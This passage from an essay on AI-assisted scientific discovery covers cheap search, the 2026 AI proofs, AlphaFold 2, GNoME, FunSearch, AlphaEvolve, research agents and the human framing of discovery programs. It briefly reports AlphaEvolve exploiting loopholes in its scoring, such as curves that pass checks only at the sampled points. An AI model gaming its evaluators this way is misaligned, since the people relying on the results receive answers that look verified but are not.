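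One of these proofs also shows how much search time depends on knowing where to look. Prover9 needed several hours to find it with general settings. After the team had the proof, they tuned the settings to that problem, and Prover9 found it again in 0.2 seconds, tens of thousands of times faster.

Other questions turned out to be easier than the original ones. In the 1890s the logician Ernst Schröder began to classify 990 laws for quasigroups, which are magmas whose multiplication tables contain every element exactly once in each row and column, as in a sudoku. Le Floch (2026), in *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws*, completed the classification alone with simple scripts and two free programs. Le Floch looked for a very small counterexample to each implication, then gave Prover9 one second to find a proof, and finally searched longer for a counterexample.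 After the settings were adjusted somewhat, this procedure settled every implication that mattered, with a finite counterexample for every false one.

Nobody knew in advance that quasigroups would be so much easier, and their strict tables might suggest that they would be harder to construct. It is therefore risky to estimate how much of a field is cheap search from the nature of its questions. It may be better to run a cheap search for a day and count the questions it leaves unsolved.

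One question from the original project is still open: whether the law x = y◇(x◇((y◇x)◇y)) implies x = ((x◇x)◇x)◇x in every finite magma. Bolan and colleagues showed that the implication fails in some infinite magma and suspect it fails in some finite one too, but most of their methods can't produce a finite counterexample. They also obtained some false proofs of the finite implication by misplacing a "for all" in the input to a prover. Le Floch still listed the question as undetermined in November 2026.

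### The famous problems of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, large general models solved three problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and no small specialized system had come close to solving any of them.

3-SAT is a type of puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is of this type, because each triple must contain at least one red and one blue number. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-written refutation with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal version of its model Claude had found the central algorithm with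 no human input. This may not make any particular puzzle quicker to solve, since the advantage may appear only when n is enormous.

The second problem, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of computing a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables, a computer can find the determinant quickly because many terms cancel. Computer scientists had suspected since the 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of this.

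The third was the Riemann hypothesis. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula predicts roughly how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the prediction can be from the true count. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which also credits Claude. The proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

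Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computation this took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains, but we can estimate a minimum. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a line of Lean contains 15 tokens, 17 million lines contain about 250 million. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs around 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Writing out the finished proof once would then take 5 × 10^19 operations, which is 50 times the limit for cheap search, so the proof was not cheap search even if the model was ten times smaller. This estimate leaves out every failed attempt. It also leaves out training the model, which probably took millions of times as much computation.

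Finding the proof also took more than one request. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a different new result. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, for the successful proof, Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So an expert still did some of the set-up, whereas Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis apparently needed much less help.

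These results show that a large model was sufficient, but not that one was necessary. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's. The answer was therefore fairly short, and a smaller program could in principle have written it down, but finding it was difficult. In the Equational Theories Project, people could list the available moves, which were to substitute one expression for another or fill in an entry in a table. Nobody could write such a list for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the next step might be a new definition or an idea from another field. A general model can suggest such steps because it has learned from much of the mathematical literature.

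Blind search couldn't replace this knowledge, because with ten choices at each step it reaches the limit after only 16 steps. Theorem provers get much further by reusing intermediate results. Vampire found proofs of more than 100 steps in the Equational Theories Project, but that is still very far from 17 million lines.

It is also hard to predict which problems will remain out of reach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters expected it in 2035.

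### Is solving problems the point?

On 11 September 2026, before any of these three results, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. To them, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Famous problems have usually been valuable because people had to develop new ideas to solve them. If a machine produces an answer without ideas that people can use, mathematicians may gain much less from it.

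Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), who studied a related problem with users of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, say that automated systems often find mathematical objects that give little insight into why a result holds.

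The answers are still worth having. Mathematicians have published many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now delete that condition. Programs can also make some machine proofs easier to read. Vampire found a 62-step proof of one implication in the Equational Theories Project, and Tao challenged people to find a better one. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule, 2026) describes a program that reduced it to 20 steps, and reduced another proof from 151 steps to 10. But a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand, and nobody has done anything similar for a proof of 17 million lines.

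If the medallists are right, a count of solved problems overstates how much of mathematics AI has automated. That seems correct to me, but AI still solved those problems.

 

Le Floch's programs settled every implication between the quasigroup laws. All the laws outside two well-understood families turned out to involve abelian groups, in which the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter. Le Floch could prove this for each law separately but has no general explanation for it.

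The other example concerns the law x = x◇((y◇z)◇(x◇z)). Participants in the Equational Theories Project developed a theory of which expressions are equal under this law, and used it to refute some implications. Computer searches later found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary for that purpose. Bolan and colleagues write that if the counterexamples had come first, they would not have found the theory.

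## Which discoveries needed large models or large data?

Several of the best-known successes of AI in the natural sciences also exceeded the limit for cheap search. One is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind completed in 2020 to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from an organism's DNA, but measuring the shape takes an experiment. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), one such experiment costs about $100,000 and can take years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) found that, after decades of this work, measured shapes covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in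 human proteins.

### What AlphaFold 2 learned

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. Suppose a protein's 20th and 75th amino acids touch when it folds. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may only keep working if the other becomes smaller. Across thousands of related proteins in different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they are close in space.

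*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes a protein's sequence and the sequences of its relatives as input. It keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain. Its 48 blocks of layers pass information between the two tables and make the pairs consistent with each other. For example, if amino acid A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. The last part of the network places each amino acid in space. During training, a program compares these positions with the measured ones and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

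Something like a search still happens inside the network. Jumper and colleagues read out the structure that AlphaFold 2 predicted after each block. For one protein, the prediction reached its final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus, the network kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly its full depth.

In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

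Training took about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, this was about 3 × 10^21 operations, or 3,000 times the limit for cheap search. The workstation would need 95 years. Epoch AI's figures suggest a similar amount of computation. Its *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that the leading models of protein and DNA sequences took 10^22 operations or more to train, and it finds elsewhere that the top protein language models take about ten times as much computation to train as specialized models such as AlphaFold.

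The search for the method behind AlphaFold 2 took a lot of computation, but the trained network needs little for each prediction. A protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor, or about 6 × 10^14 operations at 10^13 a second. The training comes to only 1.5 × 10^13 operations per protein when divided among the more than 200 million proteins in AlphaFold's public database, which is less than the prediction takes.

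### Why had smaller methods stalled?

A protein chain has too many possible shapes to try them all. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain would have 5 × 10^47 shapes.

Simulating the physics of folding is better but still too slow. A simulation advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^-15 seconds), and many proteins take a millisecond or longer to fold, which requires at least 5 × 10^11 steps. If each step takes 10^8 operations for the protein and the surrounding water, one protein takes 5 × 10^19 operations, 50 times the limit. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes such simulations as infeasible for proteins of more than 50 amino acids.

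Other programs copied the measured shape of a related protein, which fails when no related protein has been measured. Since 1994 researchers have compared methods in a contest called CASP, where teams predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet released. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow progress until 2016, with hard proteins still intractable. Deep learning brought the first large improvement in 2018.

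Later experiments suggest that good design mattered as much to protein structure prediction as data and computation did. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and retrained it on smaller sets of proteins. The original training set had about 132,000 measured structures. With 10,000 of them, the rebuilt model scored just over 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.83 with all of them. With 1,000, it scored 0.64. The first AlphaFold, which learned from more than 100,000 proteins, had a median score of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. A better network therefore made up for a great deal of missing data, although the comparison is loose because the two models were tested on different proteins.

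Most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy can also be reached with a small fraction of the computation. Ahdritz and colleagues got about 90 per cent of the final accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time. Three per cent of AlphaFold 2's training is 9 × 10^19 operations, which is still 90 times the limit of 10^18. But at about $2 an hour per chip, even the full run would have cost about $34,000. If computation becomes ten times cheaper every five years, the full run would have cost $3.4 million in 2010 and the shorter one about $100,000. A well-funded laboratory could have paid for the shorter run then, but nobody knew what model to train.

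The measured structures were far more expensive. At $100,000 each, 132,000 of them cost about $13 billion, and even 10,000 would cost $1 billion. AlphaFold 2 also relied on databases of billions of protein sequences collected for other purposes. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of the largest databases, average accuracy fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Accuracy also drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. A small project couldn't have done this from scratch, mainly because the data was too expensive.

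### How many of GNoME's crystals are new?

GNoME (2023), also from Google DeepMind, used neural networks to search for stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if it couldn't lower its energy by splitting into other known crystals. A program generated candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated their energies. A slower physics calculation then checked the promising ones, and the results became new training data for the network. Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that passed rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent.

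Amil Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind reported 2.2 million crystals that were stable relative to those already known. When they also compared the new crystals with each other, 381,000 remained stable. If each physics calculation took ten hours on one processor core at 10^10 operations a second, checking the 2.2 million alone took about 8 × 10^20 operations, 800 times the limit. A small program could have generated the candidates, but most of them would have been unstable, wasting the calculations used to check them.

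It is less clear whether the crystals are discoveries. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them useless for most purposes, and others were small variations on known materials. The calculations also assume perfectly ordered crystals, the assumption that caused trouble for A-Lab. Laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which shows that some of the predictions are right but is little evidence about the other 99.8 per cent.

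AlphaFold 2 had a much better evaluator than GNoME. CASP compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with measurements that its developers hadn't seen, while GNoME's crystals were mostly checked against another calculation. Griffin and colleagues write that DeepMind looks for problems with a huge search space, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. The search for new crystals meets these conditions if success means low calculated energy, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a crystal is useful.

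### Language models that write candidates

AlphaFold and GNoME were trained on scientific data. FunSearch (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead pairs a language model trained to write computer code with an evaluator that needs little compute.

Its best-known result is about a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three possible values for each. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. There are 81 cards, and the largest collection that contains no set has 20. Mathematicians study the same question with more features. With eight, there are 6,561 cards and about 10^1,975 possible collections, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 cards.

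FunSearch looked for a short program that builds a good collection. People wrote most of the program, which goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set. They left out the function that decides the priorities. The loop then ran as follows:

1. The language model receives two earlier versions of the function, with the better one last, and writes a new version.
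2. The evaluator runs the program with the new function and counts the cards in the resulting collection.
3. If the function works, a database stores it with its score.
4. The database supplies two more functions, usually good ones, and the loop starts again.

One of these functions produced a collection of 512 cards. The collection is easy to check because any two cards determine the third card that would complete a set. The 512 cards form about 131,000 pairs, so the check takes around a million operations.

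The language model accounts for most of the computation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that one experiment with 2 million samples would take 15 graphics processors two days and cost $800 to $1,400. At 10^14 operations a second per processor, that is about 2.6 × 10^20 operations. Their estimate was for StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took another 9 × 10^22 operations.

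AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method from one short function to whole programs of hundreds of lines, using stronger models from Google's Gemini family. One of the programs it wrote found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. Its developers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about three-quarters and beat it on about a fifth. It also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. DeepMind didn't report the cost per problem.

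### Could a smaller model do the same?

The size of the model mattered little for FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the results weren't very sensitive to the choice of model, provided it had been trained on enough code, and that a fast model could make up for weaker suggestions by producing more. AlphaEvolve's results, however, got worse when the developers used only a small model, and also when they kept the large models but removed the evolutionary loop. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions where FunSearch needed millions, so the better model replaced a lot of trial and error.

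Sometimes the language model is unnecessary. Timo Berthold and colleagues took several of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems, such as packing shapes as tightly as possible, and rewrote them as optimization problems for two existing programs that contain no language model. The unmodified programs matched the best known answers and in several cases improved on them. Part of AlphaEvolve's success therefore came from applying search to problems that few people had attacked with good software, rather than from using a large model. Berthold and colleagues still had to know how to rewrite the problems, and AlphaEvolve can help people who don't know how.

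An evaluator that takes little compute also has to be strict. When Terence Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, it sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring. For example, if an evaluator checks that a curve stays above zero at a thousand points, a program can raise its score with a curve that dips below zero between those points. Eureqa's developers had a similar problem with formulas that were constant for uninteresting reasons.

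The cost of checking results limits where this method can be used. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) points out that biomedicine lacks the nearly free checking available in mathematics, and that each biomedical test gives only part of the answer. Two million laboratory tests at $10 each would cost $20 million, compared with about $1,000 for FunSearch's experiment.

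### What do research agents get right?

A research agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and decides what to do next. Agents are meant to carry out a whole project, whereas FunSearch only fills in a missing function.

The AI Scientist (2024), from the company Sakana AI, produced machine learning papers. It proposed an idea, edited existing code to test it, ran the experiment, then wrote and reviewed the paper. Machine learning suits such a system because experiments in the field run on a computer.

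Google's Co-Scientist (2025) uses several copies of a language model to propose biomedical hypotheses. Some copies write hypotheses, others criticize them, and a tournament ranks the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs. Robin (2025), from the non-profit FutureHouse, also interprets experimental results. It suggested treating a common cause of blindness by helping cells in the eye clear away waste, and proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs, and Robin used the data to choose a second round of drugs to test. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The drug worked on cells in a dish, but this is far from showing that it helps patients.

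Kosmos (2025), from FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific, takes a data set and a goal and works for up to 12 hours. In a typical run it reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Aletheia (2026), from Google DeepMind, writes solutions to mathematics problems, checks them in ordinary language and revises them.

The next table compares what people found when they checked these systems. It also includes the Chalmers yeast system from the section on experiments.

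| System | Cost | What held up |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | About $15 per paper | 58% of experiments ran without failing from coding errors |
| Co-Scientist | No published price | 2 of 3 suggested targets for treating liver scarring worked in lab-grown tissue |
| Kosmos | $200 per run | 79% of statements were accurate |
| Aletheia | No published price | 13 of 200 solutions correctly answered the intended problem |
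| Chalmers yeast system | No published price | 3 of 9 hypotheses correctly predicted the effect |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Code that runs can still test a worthless idea. Joeran Beel and colleagues, who found the coding errors, also found that the AI Scientist presented well-known techniques as new. In the liver study, the researchers also chose two targets themselves, and neither worked, but five targets are too few to show that the machine chooses better than people.

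The figures for Kosmos are more informative because the reviewers divided the statements by type. About 86 per cent of statements based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82 per cent of those based on the literature, but only 58 per cent of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. A report with ten such interpretations would contain about four inaccurate ones on average, and the reader wouldn't know which. Running code gives an agent some feedback, but it gets no similar feedback when it misinterprets a result.

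Tony Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia a harder test. They ran it on 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's questions listed as open, then had mathematicians grade 200 of its candidate solutions. The mathematicians found that 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered an unintended reading of the question, often a trivial one. Several of the remaining 13 were already in the literature. Models have improved enormously since then, as the proofs of autumn 2026 show. Requiring proofs in Lean would have caught the 137 wrong answers automatically, but not the 50 misreadings if the system had also translated the questions into Lean.

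People's time now costs more than the computation. Beel and colleagues reported about three and a half hours of human work for each of the AI Scientist's papers. At $50 an hour, that is $175, more than ten times the price of the run. If an agent produces ten times as many reports at the same accuracy, its users have ten times as much to check.

The published successes are also selected from a larger number of attempts, and outsiders rarely know how many. Kosmos's developers, for instance, described seven discoveries but did not say how many runs led nowhere. Zitnik and colleagues accept that several AI systems have produced lab-confirmed findings, but call the evidence for a complete loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". In their December review, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to explore and execute on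 a large scale while people continue to frame the problems and judge the results.

### Do large models replace small programs?

Most research agents use small programs as tools. ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, connected a language model to 18 existing tools for tasks such as planning how to make a molecule. Kosmos writes its own programs to analyse data. Agents use programs partly to save computation. A large language model needs about 200 billion operations to write one token, while an ordinary program can check FunSearch's 512 cards in about a million, without making arithmetic mistakes.

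Biologists also seem to be using language models alongside their specialized tools. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, almost as many as acknowledge specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold. The two kinds of tool probably do different jobs, since a language model can help write a paper or an analysis script but can't match AlphaFold at predicting the shape of a new protein.

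The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for expecting large general systems to outperform specialized ones in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computation later overtook those programs. He concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

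The argument counts against DENDRAL's hand-written rules more than against cheap search, since search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. It fits the history of mathematics well. Provers with carefully chosen settings did excellent work on short equations, but general models solved the famous problems. The argument also partly fits protein prediction. AlphaFold 2 learned what people had tried to write down as rules, and its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, improved further even though it dropped some of the built-in geometry.

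AlphaFold 2's design includes a lot of human knowledge, such as the rule that distances among three points must fit a triangle, and the use of related sequences. Meta's ESMFold relied on a general language model of proteins with up to 15 billion parameters and didn't look up related sequences. It predicted structures faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurately on average, and its language model took more computation to train than AlphaFold 2. When measured structures are scarce, a network with the right geometry built in can learn more from each one.

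Small models also do best when the task is narrow and people have already defined it well. Prover9 settles most questions about short equations in a second, and genetic search still does well at fitting formulas. Replacing either with a general model that reasons for an hour would not improve the results. Sutton's lesson is about which methods do best as computation grows, but more computation would add very little on these problems.

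Small models can still take a lot of computation to train. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that ESM2-150M, a protein model with about a thousandth as many parameters as a large language model, took around 10^21 operations, 1,000 times the limit for cheap search. The computation used to train specialized models is also growing. *STORM* (2026) reports that an open model in the style of AlphaFold 3 took 86,016 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per processor, this is about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, 40 times as many as AlphaFold 2 took.

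### How quickly does an expensive capability become cheap?

A capability that needs a large model today may not need one for long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 now would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two.

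Roodman and Bye find that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculates that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half in a year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models write many more tokens before they answer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the price of meeting last year's standard can fall sharply while researchers spend the savings on harder problems or longer reasoning. The price per completed task is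 more relevant for a research agent, but it excludes the cost of having a person check the answer.

The price of using a model is also a poor guide to the total computation behind it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Anyone with such a card can therefore run a capable research assistant at home, but training a model like that takes far more hardware and can remain expensive long after running it becomes cheap.

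AlphaFold 2 shows how long the second step might take. Its training used 3,000 times the computation allowed for cheap search. If computation keeps getting ten times cheaper every five years, a workstation that costs the same as one today could do the full training in 12 days by about 2044. It could do the shorter run, which gives 90 per cent of the accuracy, in the same time by about 2036. Better algorithms could bring both dates forward.

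The cost of data won't fall at the same rate. Epoch AI found that the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of measured structures, grew by only 6.5 per cent between 2022 and 2023, a rate at which it would take 11 years to double. Ahdritz and colleagues counted just 1,664 structures in it for RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, and faster computers won't increase the number of measured structures.

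## How much work did people do before the search began?

Before FunSearch could look for large collections of cards, people wrote most of the program and decided which function to leave blank. The estimate of 2.6 × 10^20 operations covers only computation, so it leaves out this work, as do the other operation counts so far.

*The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (Langley, 1998; later version 2000) examines the human role in seven new discoveries that programs helped make. It lists five ways people shape the result: they formulate the problem as one a program can solve, choose the representation, prepare the data, adjust the algorithm, and filter and interpret the output. Langley recommends such help as the best way to use discovery programs, although earlier writers had criticized it.

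The next table applies this list to two of the discoveries. In one, Ross King, Stephen Muggleton and others used a program called Progol to find rules that predict which nitro compounds cause mutations. In the other, MECHEM, the program that found reaction pathways chemists had missed, proposed the steps a reaction might take.

| What people did | Rules for mutations | Reaction pathways |
|---|---|---|
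| Formulated the problem | Sort compounds into those that cause mutations and those that don't | List the simplest series of steps from starting materials to products |
| Chose the representation | Atoms and the bonds between them | Steps with at most two reactants and two products |
| Prepared the data | Used test results for 230 compounds and set a cut-off between the two groups | Recorded which substances chemists had observed |
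| Adjusted the algorithm | Limited the length of the rules and the errors they could make | Added chemical constraints and ran the search again |
| Interpreted the output | Judged whether the rules made chemical sense | Tested 41 candidate pathways for one reaction in the laboratory |

The choice of representation probably mattered most for the mutation rules. Langley's example of a rule the program found is that a compound causes mutations if a carbon atom outside any aromatic ring is attached by a single bond to a six-membered aromatic ring (a ring like the one in benzene). This rule depends on how particular atoms connect, so it wouldn't have been in the search space if King and the others had described each molecule only by overall properties such as weight and solubility.

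MECHEM's representation let it propose substances that no chemist had listed. For example, if ethane (C₂H₆) breaks into a hydrogen atom and something unknown, the unknown part must be C₂H₅, because the atoms on both sides have to match. The program can work out intermediates this way as it runs, whereas a chemist tends to start with familiar ones.

Raúl Valdés-Pérez, who wrote MECHEM, thought this was typical. In *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, Valdes-Perez (1996) mentions an article in which he compared three discoveries his group had made with computers, in biology, chemistry and physics. He concluded that each depended on a new representation. The programs succeeded because they searched spaces unlike those people had searched before. The new representations often borrowed parts from elsewhere in science or computing.

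Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, writes that the right representation makes discovery "nearly effortless". In one well-known game, for example, two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find it hard to play well. But if you write the numbers in three rows, 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, every winning trio lies on a straight line, and the game becomes noughts and crosses. Finding such a representation can take a lot of effort, though. Epstein describes a person who worked through seven representations of a simple game in 24 hours, the last of which gave a perfect strategy for a whole class of games.

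### Was the answer already in the data?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that turning a mass of observations into an organized description is a fundamental part of thinking. Programs like BACON skip this step because people write the description by hand, which they considered a serious fault in much of AI. They rejected the defence that another program could supply the descriptions later, because they thought perception can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle.

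To rediscover Kepler's third law, BACON was given a table that included the length of each planet's year. Nobody can observe that length directly from Earth, because Earth is moving too. Mars lines up opposite the Sun about every 780 days. To work out Mars's year of 687 days from that, you have to assume that both planets go round the Sun, and then calculate that 1/365.25 − 1/780 = 1/687.

The equivalent intervals for Jupiter and Saturn are 399 and 378 days. If BACON's table had listed these intervals instead of the planets' years, BACON would have found nothing with its three rules, because no product of powers of the intervals and the distances is constant. The column of years already depends on much of Copernicus's theory.

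But Kepler didn't have to create that column either. Copernicus had published his theory in 1543, and by 1596 Kepler had both the distances and the years and was looking for a relation between them. He published a wrong one that year and found the right one in 1618. Copernicus's distances were rough, giving values of D³/P² from 0.89 for Saturn to 1.01 for Jupiter. A program with a wide enough margin for error could have found the law in 1596, although it might have accepted some false laws too.

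This supports the reply from BACON's developers, Simon and colleagues, that they gave the program the same sorts of data that scientists of the time had. Valdes-Perez argued more generally that it doesn't matter whether a program chooses its own variables, because all science relies on the work of predecessors and nobody thinks less of a scientist for having co-authors. In his view, the important question is whether the program is the first to automate a task.

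That is a good defence of the programs as computer science research, but it leaves open how much of the discovery they automated, which matters more for a forecast. If a program can do Kepler's part of the work but not Copernicus's, people still have to do the equivalent of Copernicus's part for the next law.

*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment that isolated Kepler's part of the work, finding the law in the numbers. Simon and Yulin Qin gave fourteen students the numbers without labels, and four found the law. Simon could fairly conclude that this step needs no special genius. Chalmers and colleagues could reply that the students succeeded because somebody had already removed everything except the two columns that mattered.

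A harder version of the experiment would hide those two columns among 18 irrelevant ones. Many students would probably give up, but a program would only have to try 48 combinations of small exponents on each of the 190 pairs of columns, or 9,120 formulas in total. So choosing among existing columns can take little computation. It is much harder to create a column that nobody has thought of, such as the length of a year on Mars as seen from the Sun.

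Langley and others also defended the historical tests on the grounds that a program could fail them. Džeroski, Langley and Todorovski (2007), in *Computational Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, say that such tests ruled out many methods, and that the new discoveries of 1990 to 2000 answered the critics directly. Those discoveries do show that programs can find things that weren't already known, but they don't answer the objection from Chalmers and colleagues, because people chose the representations for the new discoveries too.

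### The rediscovery of oxygen

The objection is stronger against STAHLp, a program that Donald Rose and Langley described in 1986. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, compare its "discovery" of oxygen with what eighteenth-century chemists knew. When those chemists heated a metal slowly, it often turned into a powder called a calx (now called an oxide). Most of them thought the metal had lost phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to make things burn.

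STAHLp started with two beliefs. One came from the chemist Georg Stahl, and the other from an experiment by Joseph Priestley:

- Mercury consists of calx of mercury and phlogiston.
- Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

The program replaced "mercury" in Priestley's statement with Stahl's description of it. This gave

calx = calx + phlogiston + gas

and cancelling the calx left

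nothing = phlogiston + gas

STAHLp treated this as an error and looked for a way to balance the equation. It had four options: add both substances to the left, remove both from the right, or add either one to the left and remove the other from the right. The program traced each repair back to the original beliefs and chose the one that affected the fewest other beliefs. This put the gas on the same side as mercury in Stahl's belief. For the equation to balance, phlogiston also has to be removed, which leaves mercury + gas = calx, the modern explanation with oxygen as the gas.

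Searching four candidates takes very little computation, but the search works only because Rose and Langley picked two beliefs from a large and contradictory literature as its inputs. Lead was known to gain weight when heated, but the evidence for other metals was inconclusive or even negative. Battleday and Gershman suggest that the program might have reached a different conclusion if its inputs had also included, for example, the observation that pouring nitrous acid on mercury produces coloured fumes.

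STAHLp also treated the gas as a substance like any other. Chemists in continental Europe didn't think air could take part in chemical combinations, so they didn't consider the gas a possible ingredient of a calx. Antoine Lavoisier had to change that view before he could explain calcination.

Finally, the program assumed conservation of mass by treating "nothing = phlogiston + gas" as a contradiction. Many chemists of the time believed that substances, including diamonds and phlogiston, could dissipate into nothing. They also didn't routinely measure the air around their experiments, so their equations seldom balanced. An equation with nothing on one side would therefore have been weaker evidence of a mistake for them than it was in STAHLp.

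The critics are right about this case. STAHLp shows how someone might repair two conflicting beliefs, which is a real part of scientific reasoning, but most of the work was in reaching those beliefs and seeing the conflict. The defence that a program could fail a historical test is also weak here, because the developers could have tried another pair of beliefs if the first had given the wrong answer.

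### What experts forget to mention

People can also leave out knowledge that a program needs. *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (Bridewell and Langley, 2010) describes a program called IPM that builds models to explain how things change over time. People give it a library of processes, such as growth, death and predation, each with its own equations. IPM combines processes into a model, fits the model's parameters and checks it against data.

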